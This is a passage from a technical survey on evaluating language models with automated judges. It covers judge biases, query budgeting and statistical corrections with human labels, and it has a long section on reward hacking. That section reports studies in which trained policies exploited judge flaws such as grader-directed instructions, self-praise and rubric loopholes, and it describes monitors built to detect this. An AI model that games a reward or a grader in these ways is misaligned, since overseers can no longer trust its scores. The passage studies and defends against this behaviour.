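Metric Match works when a subset that is typical of the agreement between models is also typical of the agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues tested it with five judges on 15 sets of human scores, covering medical texts, stories and news summaries. Its average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. However, it beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials, so a team that validates its judge once has a slightly better than even chance of benefiting from Metric Match over random selection.

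The advantage was largest with five to fifteen labels and had nearly disappeared by 50. Metric Match is therefore most useful when labels come from specialists. In a medical example, Unell and colleagues calculate that it would save 25 labels, or $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour. At the running example's price, 25 labels cost $125. Metric Match estimates correlations between scores on a scale, and its guarantees don't cover sensitivity or specificity. A team buying 200 ordinary comparisons should sample at random, especially because the methods for correcting a judge's score with human labels usually require a random sample.

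### Position, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern. Zheng and colleagues identified three biases in their early study of GPT-4 as a judge. A judge with position bias favours the response in a particular position, first or second, regardless of content. A judge with length bias, also called verbosity bias, favours the longer response, and one with self-preference favours responses from its own model family.

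Position bias is the easiest bias to correct. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first response in 10% of comparisons and is fair in the rest. If the new model always comes first, it will win 55% of comparisons against an equally good model. Randomising the order removes this advantage, but these picks still add noise. Running each comparison in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties catches them, but raises the price per comparison from one cent to two.

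Correcting for length is harder because people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer. AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. This can remove a real improvement along with the bias, for example if the new model's answers are longer because they are more complete. A team with human labels on the same pairs can check the judge for length bias by comparing its win rate with the human win rate, first where the new model's response is longer and then where it is shorter. A preference for longer responses is not bias if humans share it, but the judge is biased if it picks the longer response more often than humans do in both groups.

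Self-preference matters most when a team compares its model with a competitor's. Two checkpoints of the same policy belong to the same family, so most of the bias should cancel. A judge from a family unrelated to either model avoids direct self-preference, though it may share other biases with them.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to correct several biases at once. It treats a bias as misplaced confidence within a group of comparisons. For example, a judge might be 70% confident in the first response across a set of comparisons. People might also prefer that response 70% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it is longer and 80% when it is shorter. The judge's confidence is then right on average, but too high when the first response is longer and too low when it is shorter. CallM uses human labels to adjust the confidence until it is approximately right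 in many overlapping groups. It can work from a numerical summary of the text, so the team doesn't have to name every bias in advance.

On five preference benchmarks, the method reduced errors for both named and unnamed groups and made the judge more accurate. It does not remove all bias. Its mathematical guarantee is weaker for rare groups, and it can leave a bias unchanged if the numerical summary doesn't capture it. A team can fix the second problem for biases it already knows about by adding explicit inputs, such as which response is longer or which comes from the judge's model family.

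Better prompts help less reliably. Calderon and colleagues found that four worked examples in the prompt improved nearly every judge, but asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases. Combining several judges did no better than giving one judge examples.

A team can't infer from these results how much bias remains in its own judge, and measuring that bias takes many labels. If a group has 100 comparisons and the judge and human disagree on 20% of them, the gap between their win rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A five-point bias towards long answers could easily go unnoticed, even though it is as large as the improvement to be detected in the running example.

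### Spending the judge's own budget

A language model can give the same response different scores on different calls. Averaging repeated calls reduces only this random variation. If one call has a standard deviation of σ and the judge's average score is b points too high, the typical error after n calls is

√(b² + σ²/n)

With σ = 1 and b = 0.3 on a five-point scale, the error is 1.04 points after one call, 0.44 after ten and 0.32 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.3 however many calls are made.

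If a team does need precise scores for individual responses, it should query the judge more often about responses whose scores vary widely than about those that get nearly the same score every time. The method in Saha and colleagues' judge-budget paper sends each new query to the response with the highest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the response's scores and n is the number of queries it has already had. Over time, each response receives a share of the queries proportional to its variance. Since the team doesn't know the variances in advance, the method starts with an equal number of queries for every response and then uses cautious, slightly high estimates of the variance.

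The number of queries saved depends on how uneven the variances are. If 100 responses have a variance of 1 and 900 have a variance of 0.1, the method needs about a fifth as many queries as equal allocation to get the same error on the worst-estimated response. In simulations with 1,000 responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset, Saha and colleagues found that it needed about half as many. With GPT-4.1 nano scoring helpfulness, 50,000 queries gave a worst error of 0.265 points, compared with 0.291 for 100,000 queries spread equally. The method used the first 20,164 queries to estimate the variances, and a poor choice of one setting eliminated its advantage at 50,000 queries.

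*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to several judges with different prices. The best judge for each response is the one with the lowest product of price and variance. Suppose one judge costs $0.01 a call and another $0.05. On a difficult response where their variances are 1 and 0.1, the products are 0.01 and 0.005, so the more expensive judge is better. On an easy response where the variances are 0.1 and 0.05, the products are 0.001 and 0.0025, so the cheaper judge is better. Splitting the queries for one response between the two never improves on using the better judge alone.

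This method also has to estimate the variances first, by querying every judge about every response several times. It beat equal allocation on synthetic data and on HelpSteer2 scores from three judges, and approached the accuracy of an ideal allocation as the budget grew. But those three judges had the same price, so only the synthetic data tested the trade-off between price and reliability.

Both methods assume that judges are right on average. On HelpSteer2, Lee and colleagues found that the error levelled off above zero as they added queries, which they suggest may reflect a gap between the judges' average scores and the human consensus. Choosing judges by variance can make the problem worse, because it favours a judge that gives every response 4 out of 5 and so has no variance. The team needs to check for bias before it uses either method.

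These methods also solve a different problem from estimating a win rate. Saha and colleagues used 50,000 queries, an average of 50 per response, which makes sense when each score matters individually. For a win rate, judging new prompts usually reduces the error more than judging old ones again, as with human raters. The savings would also be small in the running example, where halving the $150 cost of judging every checkpoint would save $75, the price of 15 human comparisons.

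### Validating a judge for a policy still in training

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change as the policy's responses change. The policy may learn a new style, start giving longer answers, or stop making the obvious mistakes that the judge used to catch.

Suppose 60% of the policy's responses are good at step 100, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The judge accepts 56% of the responses. At step 3,000, still only 60% of the responses are good, but the bad ones have become more convincing and the judge's specificity has fallen to 0.5, so it accepts 68%. The 12-point rise looks like progress, and validating the judge on more responses from step 100 would not reveal the problem.

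An alternative annotator test from step 100 has the same limitation, as does a bias correction fitted to early responses. To find out whether the judge still works, people have to label responses from a recent checkpoint. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.5 with 80% power takes about 40 bad responses from each checkpoint. If 40% of responses are bad, people have to label about 100 per checkpoint, which costs about $500 at $5 a label. Detecting a smaller fall, from 0.8 to 0.7, would take nearly 300 bad responses per checkpoint and cost more than $3,600 each time.

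## How models learn to exploit automated judges

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy learns to exploit a judge's mistakes. This can happen only if the policy produces the flawed behaviour at least occasionally and the judge rewards it. Training cannot reinforce a flaw that the policy never produces, and a flaw becomes rarer during training if the judge reliably rejects it.

### Which flaws a policy finds

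Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two requirements in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Exposure, N × p × FPR, is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses at each training step. N is the number of responses the policy generates per step, the propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the flaw, and the false-positive rate FPR is the share of those flawed responses that the judge accepts.

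In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. About 2.1% of them claimed authority for an answer without working it out, and the judge accepted 61% of these, for an exposure of 3.3 accepted responses per step. Another 0.6% asserted that the answer was provable, and the judge accepted 90% of these, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy learned to claim authority, even though the judge accepted assertions of provability more often.

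To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a language-model judge that compared the policy's answer with the correct one. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of worthless response, including stray symbols, random text and instructions aimed at the grader. The original model produced such responses only 19 times in 174,760, so they added them to its fine-tuning data at three levels. The reference in this study was a rule-based program, rather than a human or a language model. It compared each final answer with the known solution and agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

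The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. Before ten further runs, the researchers recorded predictions of which flaw the policy would exploit first, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in nine.

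A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge scored 97.9% on a balanced set of the policy's right and wrong answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs. Ordinary wrong answers rarely contain the flaws that the policy uses to fool a judge, so testing accuracy on them barely measures whether the judge can catch those flaws.

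Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. The policy exploited the judge on the hard set alone in seven pairs, and never on the easy set. The likely reason lies in the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a share q, the strength of the push towards each accepted response is

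√[7(1 − q) / (8q)]

Early in training, the judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, which gives each accepted response a push of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. A wrongly accepted response therefore had more than twice the effect on hard problems, where correct answers were scarce. Averages over all prompts can hide this difference, so a team looking for exploitation should examine its hardest prompts separately.

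Blocking flaws one at a time did little to prevent exploitation. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected responses with the flaw that had the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same flaw as it had without the rule. In two others, they blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited another one 10 to 20 steps later than in the original run. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted even more often.

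In the running example, a similar audit would cost about $66, since testing 14 known flaws on 471 prompts takes 6,594 judge calls at a cent each, plus the computing time to sample the policy. But the audit covers only flaws the team has thought of, and the evidence comes from one small model trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Seeded responses made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Six of the later runs seeded only two flaws, at 3 to 3.8% of the data in total, and exposure still predicted the first exploit, but three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. The study is good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but only weak evidence about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

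### Biases in open-ended grading

In open-ended tasks, the flaws are more likely to be features of otherwise normal answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such features in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias to a judge. The judge graded each response against a rubric, and a response received a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature, which was a set of words, a fixed layout, a warm closing phrase or praise for the response itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health prompts in eight runs, each with one bias. Their reference was the same judge model's score without the bonus, which could contain its own biases.

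The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began at step 68 in the fastest run and at step 478 in the slowest, so a run can show no sign of trouble for hundreds of steps before its reward becomes misleading. Timing depended on whether the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either set of prompts. Favoured words and warm closings were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy exploited them within 120 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training for quality makes the feature more common. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, the feature's propensity rises before the policy begins to exploit it.

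After that, exploits spread faster the more easily the model could produce them. When asked directly, the model produced the favoured words, closings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but it followed the required layout, which was the slowest exploit to spread, only 66% of the time.

### Measuring exploitation as training proceeds

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much models exploit unmodified judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. A panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, supplied the reference score. The training judge and the panel scored the same responses with the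 same rubric, so any gap between their scores came from how they interpreted the criteria.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel members reject. If the training judge credits 100 new criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 60 of them, the rate is 60%. Counting only new credits focuses the measurement on what the policy has recently learned. Requiring unanimous rejection makes the estimate conservative, as long as the panel is right.

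| | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
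| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. Part of the rise may be less worrying, because a policy that has stopped improving still gains and loses borderline credits by chance. Mistakes can therefore make up a larger share of its new credits even if it has learned no new ways to exploit the judge.

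HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, provided a separate check on the medical runs, though GPT-4.1 did the grading. Both policies started at 0.214. The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450. (The paper reports a loss of a quarter, but its checkpoint scores give a fifth.) The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the peak would vary between runs.

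Most exploitation relied on ordinary grading errors. The training judge gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, only implied what the criterion required it to state, or made a related point instead of the required one. Language models classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and attributed roughly a third to each of these errors. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut such errors by a factor of about seven but barely changed their proportions.

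### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running the panel on 300 prompts takes at least 900 calls to frontier models at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. The policy first writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

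gap = average of [ℓ(y | x) − ℓ(y | x, rubric)]

Here x is the prompt, y is a response the policy writes when given the rubric, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four runs. With a weak judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising to the end or nearly so. With a strong judge, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other.

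In the weak-judge medical runs, across all three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, while stopping when the training reward peaked would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. Both losses are small because the panel's score mostly levelled off rather than collapsed. Stopping early would mainly have saved the computing time spent after the policy stopped improving.

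The gap also depends entirely on the rubric, so it can show whether the policy is still moving towards answers that satisfy the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria describe a good answer.

### When the rubric is incomplete

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric omits something that matters. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare responses from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the starting model's responses. The panel made each comparison twice, once using the rubric and once giving an overall judgement without it.

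The judge models preferred the trained policy on about 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on about 80% when they didn't. The paper's text gives the second figure as 78.4%, while the majority votes in its table work out to 82%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02 points.

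The composition of the rubrics is a plausible explanation for the decline. Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy satisfied more of the criteria for required content and slightly fewer of those against errors. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

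All of these preferences came from models, and the instructions for the comparisons without a rubric may have influenced the result. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it steers the judges away from the kind of response training produced. People asked only which answer they preferred might have chosen the longer one more often.

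A stronger training judge helped here too, roughly halving the fall in overall quality in the medical runs and reducing it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But in the strong-judge medical run, the HealthBench score and the self-internalization gap both looked healthy even though quality had still fallen, because both measure progress towards a list of criteria. Even on HealthBench's own prompts, when the panel judged responses without the rubric, it preferred the starting model's on about 57% of prompts, excluding ties.

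Rubrics can also explicitly reward the wrong answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required the exact probability that a drug would prevent certain outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for a probability of zero. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that no probability could be derived scored 36. Across 150 such questions, 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them, scored an unsupported answer at least as highly as the honest one. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy on these rubrics, but their results suggest checking how a generated rubric scores an honest statement that the evidence is insufficient before using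 the rubric as a reward.

### Stronger judges and changing rubrics

A stronger training judge is an expensive defence because it has to score every response the policy writes. If the policy in the running example wrote 256 responses per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, 3,000 steps would take 768,000 judge calls. These would cost $7,680 at one cent each, or $153,600 with a judge 20 times as expensive. Using the expensive judge only for evaluation, with 500 comparisons at each of the 30 checkpoints, would cost $3,000.

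*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded responses to prompts outside the training data. The paper calls the stronger judge's score the gold score, although that judge is also a model. With an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts, the two scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

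Rubric Dropout tries to prevent this by changing the rubric at random during training. Before each step, the method removes a fraction f of the criteria for each prompt and calculates the reward from the rest:

r(x, y) = Σ mₖ·wₖ·s(cₖ, x, y) / Σ mₖ·wₖ

Here s is the grade on criterion cₖ and wₖ is its weight, as in the ordinary rubric reward. The new term, mₖ, is 1 if the method keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. The method grades all responses to the same prompt on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards are comparable, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion earns a reward only when the method keeps that criterion, whereas a broadly better response scores well on almost any selection of criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and do not claim to have proven it.

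The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the best score each run reached and mainly slowed the later decline. Science policies trained with dropout still lost 16 to 18 points from their peaks, compared with 21.5 without it. On medical prompts, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

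When several criteria restate the same requirement, dropping one of them doesn't remove the requirement. If three criteria restate it and each has an independent one-half chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a variant, Block Dropout, that drops similar criteria together. It raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

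The smaller gains may be due to chance, because the researchers trained almost every configuration only once. They did train the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half of the criteria dropped. Its average scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% in the single run without dropout. The three-point difference between the two identical set-ups is larger than most of the reported medical gains. The improvement of about seven points in science is harder to dismiss, though it also comes from single runs. Dropout adds almost nothing to the cost of training, so it may be worth trying, but it cannot add a penalty for false claims to a rubric that lacks one.

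### What a separate evaluation judge misses

A separate evaluation judge protects against mistakes that only the training judge makes. When the policy learns to exploit such a mistake, the training score rises and the evaluation score does not. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in the evaluation judge cannot produce this pattern, but errors that change with the policy's style could create a false decline or hide a real one.

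Suppose 60% of responses are good at step 100. By step 3,000, only 50% are good, and another 30% are bad responses containing a flaw that the training judge always accepts. If neither judge makes any other mistakes, the training judge's score rises from 60% to 80%. The evaluation judge's score depends on how often the same flaw fools it:

| Flawed responses the evaluation judge accepts | Score at step 100 | Score at step 3,000 |
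|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| One third | 60% | 60% |
| Two thirds | 60% | 70% |
| All | 60% | 80% |

The evaluation judge's score falls only if it rejects more than two thirds of the flawed responses. If it rejected half of them, its score would rise, even though the judge would look much stricter than the training judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that strong models from different companies still share errors. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, but the members' macro-F1 scores against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts were only 79 to 81 out of 100. The panel's unanimous verdict did no better than its individual members. If their errors had been independent, the three would often have disagreed about responses that the experts failed, and requiring unanimity would have lowered the score.

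This comparison is limited because the expert labels covered older models' responses to different prompts. The experts' own judgements also vary, so some apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel may have been wrong when it rejected a credit that the strong judge had given.

Wang and colleagues found a case in which an automated benchmark may have missed exploitation. One of their policies had learned to praise its own responses. It scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, while a policy trained without the added bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. The researchers suggest that such exploits can match the grading model's preferences.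 The difference on Arena-Hard is small, but a team relying on that benchmark alone might have kept the worse policy.

The choice of checking model can also change how much exploitation a study finds. Qin and colleagues did not change the 45 rubrics, the answers written to exploit them or the scores. They changed only the configuration of the model that checked whether each answer was unsupported. The measured exploitation rates for the three configurations were 33%, 67% and 76%. All three configurations flagged the 15 answers that the strictest standard of proof had caught, but they used the same written notes on each question, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

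None of the four training studies used human ratings to follow the quality of the policy's answers through training:

| Study | Source of the training reward | Main reference | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Seven language-model judges | A rule-based answer checker | Hand-checked 200 of the checker's verdicts |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | A panel of three models | Experts labelled a separate set of responses; physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria |
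| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B plus an artificial bonus | Qwen3.5-27B without the bonus | Five authors checked 120 responses for signs of exploitation |

These studies are convincing evidence that policies exploit weaker judges in ways that stronger judges can detect, but they cannot measure the exploitation that the stronger judges also miss.

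### Looking for exploitation in the responses

A change in style can reveal exploitation even when every judge scores the new style highly. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that searches a training log for such changes. The agent can read the prompts, rubrics, responses and overall scores, but not the hidden bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a feature that the policy may be exploiting, counts how often the feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

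The researchers tested the agent on the six runs in which the policy had exploited the added bias. For each run, they marked the start of exploitation as the step at which the bonus had begun to raise scores and a text-matching rule found the feature in enough high-scoring responses. The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the run with the layout bias, in which the exploit spread gradually and had no clear starting point. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined one checkpoint at a time detected exploitation in only three of the six runs, and showing it the scores did not help. Many of these features look harmless in a single response and become suspicious only when they appear across many responses.

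In all six runs, the model exploited a single, artificially added bias, so the test did not measure false alarms on runs without exploitation or performance when several biases mix. The agent also cannot tell whether a new habit makes responses worse. For example, warm closings might spread because people like them.

Human raters can help settle that question with a small, targeted comparison. If the agent finds that a feature has spread, the team can select prompts where the late response contains it, the early response does not, and both judges prefer the late one. With 196 comparisons, which cost $980, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a 60% human preference for either version. If people prefer the early responses, the two judges share an error.

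## Combining human labels with judge scores

A judge that makes mistakes can still make an evaluation cheaper if people label enough comparisons to measure those mistakes. A team runs the judge on thousands of comparisons, asks people to label a random sample of them, and uses the differences between the two sets of verdicts to correct the judge's average. This removes the combined effect of the judge's biases, including any that nobody has identified.

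Even a fairly accurate judge needs correcting, because its bias can differ from one model to the next. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) graded the ten leading models of July 2024 on MMLU, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama gets 79% of the questions right, yet the resulting ranking was very different from the true one. Whenever a better model correctly answered a question that Llama had got wrong, the key counted the answer as a mistake.

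### Correcting the judge's average

For each comparison, let H be 1 if a person prefers the new model and 0 if not, and let G be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The simplest way to combine the two is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with several alternatives. The PPI estimate of the human win rate is

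(average of G over N comparisons) + (average of H − G over n other comparisons)

The judge alone grades the N comparisons. Both the judge and a person grade the n others.

Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 61% of 10,000 comparisons. People label another 500, and they prefer the new model in 53% of these, while the judge prefers it in 62%. The judge has overrated the new model by nine points on the labelled comparisons, so we subtract nine points from 61% to get a corrected win rate of 52%.

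This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. The first part has expected value E[G], the judge's long-run average, and the second has expected value E[H] − E[G], so they add up to E[H], the human win rate. E[G] cancels whatever its value, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge always picks the longer answer or flips a coin.

The labelled comparisons have to be a random sample from the same distribution as the rest. If people label only the comparisons that are difficult for the judge, the correction will reflect only the judge's errors on those. The estimate also treats the human verdicts as correct, so it keeps any bias in them.

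A poor judge makes the estimate less precise. The variance is

Var(G)/N + Var(H − G)/n

The first term is small because the team can afford many judge verdicts. The second depends on how often the judge and the raters disagree. When the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, Var(H − G) equals the disagreement rate. In the running example it is 0.20, while the variance of human verdicts alone is 0.25, so 500 labels give about the same precision as 625 would without the judge. If the disagreement rate were above 25%, PPI would be less precise than using the human labels alone. If the judge guessed at random, the team would need twice as many human labels with PPI as without it to reach the same precision.

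### Giving the judge less weight

PPI++, a tuned version of the method, avoids this problem by reducing the judge's influence when its verdicts predict human ones poorly. The estimate is

(average of H over n) + λ · [(average of G over N) − (average of G over n)]

PPI++ starts from the human win rate and adjusts for luck in which comparisons were labelled. In the example above, the judge preferred the new model in 62% of the labelled comparisons but only 61% of the others, so the labelled sample probably favoured the new model slightly. With λ at 0.6, PPI++ lowers the human win rate of 53% by 0.6 points, to 52.4%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects both averages in the brackets equally.

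Setting λ to 0 gives the human average alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The value with the lowest variance is

λ = Cov(H, G) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(G)]

When N is much larger than n, λ is the probability that people prefer the new model when the judge does, minus the probability that they prefer it when the judge prefers the old one. In the running example, these probabilities are 80% and 20%, so λ is 0.6. For evenly matched models and symmetric errors, λ equals Youden's J.

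With the best λ and a very large N, the variance falls to

Var(H) · (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. The running example's judge has a correlation of 0.6, so ρ² is 0.36 and the team needs 36% fewer human labels for the same precision. In the example with 500 labels, the standard error is about 2.2 points for the human average, 2.0 for PPI and 1.8 for PPI++.

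PPI++ needs the same kind of random sample as PPI. Its estimate is exactly unbiased only if the team chooses λ without looking at the labels used to compute the estimate. Estimating λ from those labels introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. To avoid this bias, the team can split the labels in half, estimate λ on each half, and apply it to the other half.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

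An older method comes from medical screening, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The Rogan-Gladen correction takes the judge's average, p, and works backwards through its error rates:

estimate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The biased judge described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, gave a 60% win rate to a model no better than its opponent. The correction turns this into (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%. The team estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels.

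Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled comparisons as on the others, but it allows the rate at which people prefer the new model to differ between the two sets. Suppose people prefer the new model in 50% of the labelled comparisons and in 70% of the comparisons the team wants to measure. The same judge will prefer it in 72% of the second set. PPI subtracts the ten-point error measured on the labelled set and estimates 62%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 70%.

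*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rogan-Gladen for this reason. It also suggests a pilot of about ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" human labels to decide how to split the remaining labels between estimating the judge's two error rates. But a policy that learns to exploit a judge changes the judge's error rates, so it is risky to correct one checkpoint's score with labels from another.

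When the labels are a random sample of the comparisons being measured, Rogan-Gladen has no such advantage, and it is much less precise because dividing by J magnifies every sampling error. The table shows how many human labels each method needs to match the precision of 785 human comparisons without a judge. It assumes evenly matched models, symmetric judge errors and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts.

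| Judge's agreement with people | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 942 | 659 | 4,121 |
| 80% | 628 | 502 | 1,396 |
| 90% | 314 | 283 | 442 |

With the running example's judge, a team using Rogan-Gladen would need more human labels than a team with no judge at all.

Chen and colleagues proved that this ordering holds generally in large random samples. For binary verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance any standard method can achieve, and so does estimating the win rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood. PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan-Gladen's is higher still unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 items and 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ confidence intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide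 as those from PPI++.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. The researchers kept the human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons, estimated the win rate from those votes and the judge's verdicts, and checked the estimate against all the votes. They repeated this with 1,000 random samples.

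| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often the interval contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw average | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and models |
| PPI++ or maximum likelihood | 27–30 points | About 90% |
| PPI | 35–44 points | Slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |

A Rogan-Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0 to 100% is useless for comparing two models, but the result isn't strong evidence for PPI++ either. With no judge, the usual formula gives an interval 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 human votes, so the judges seem to have contributed little or nothing. They were weak, with estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46. The correction kept their bias out of the estimate but couldn't add information that their verdicts didn't contain.

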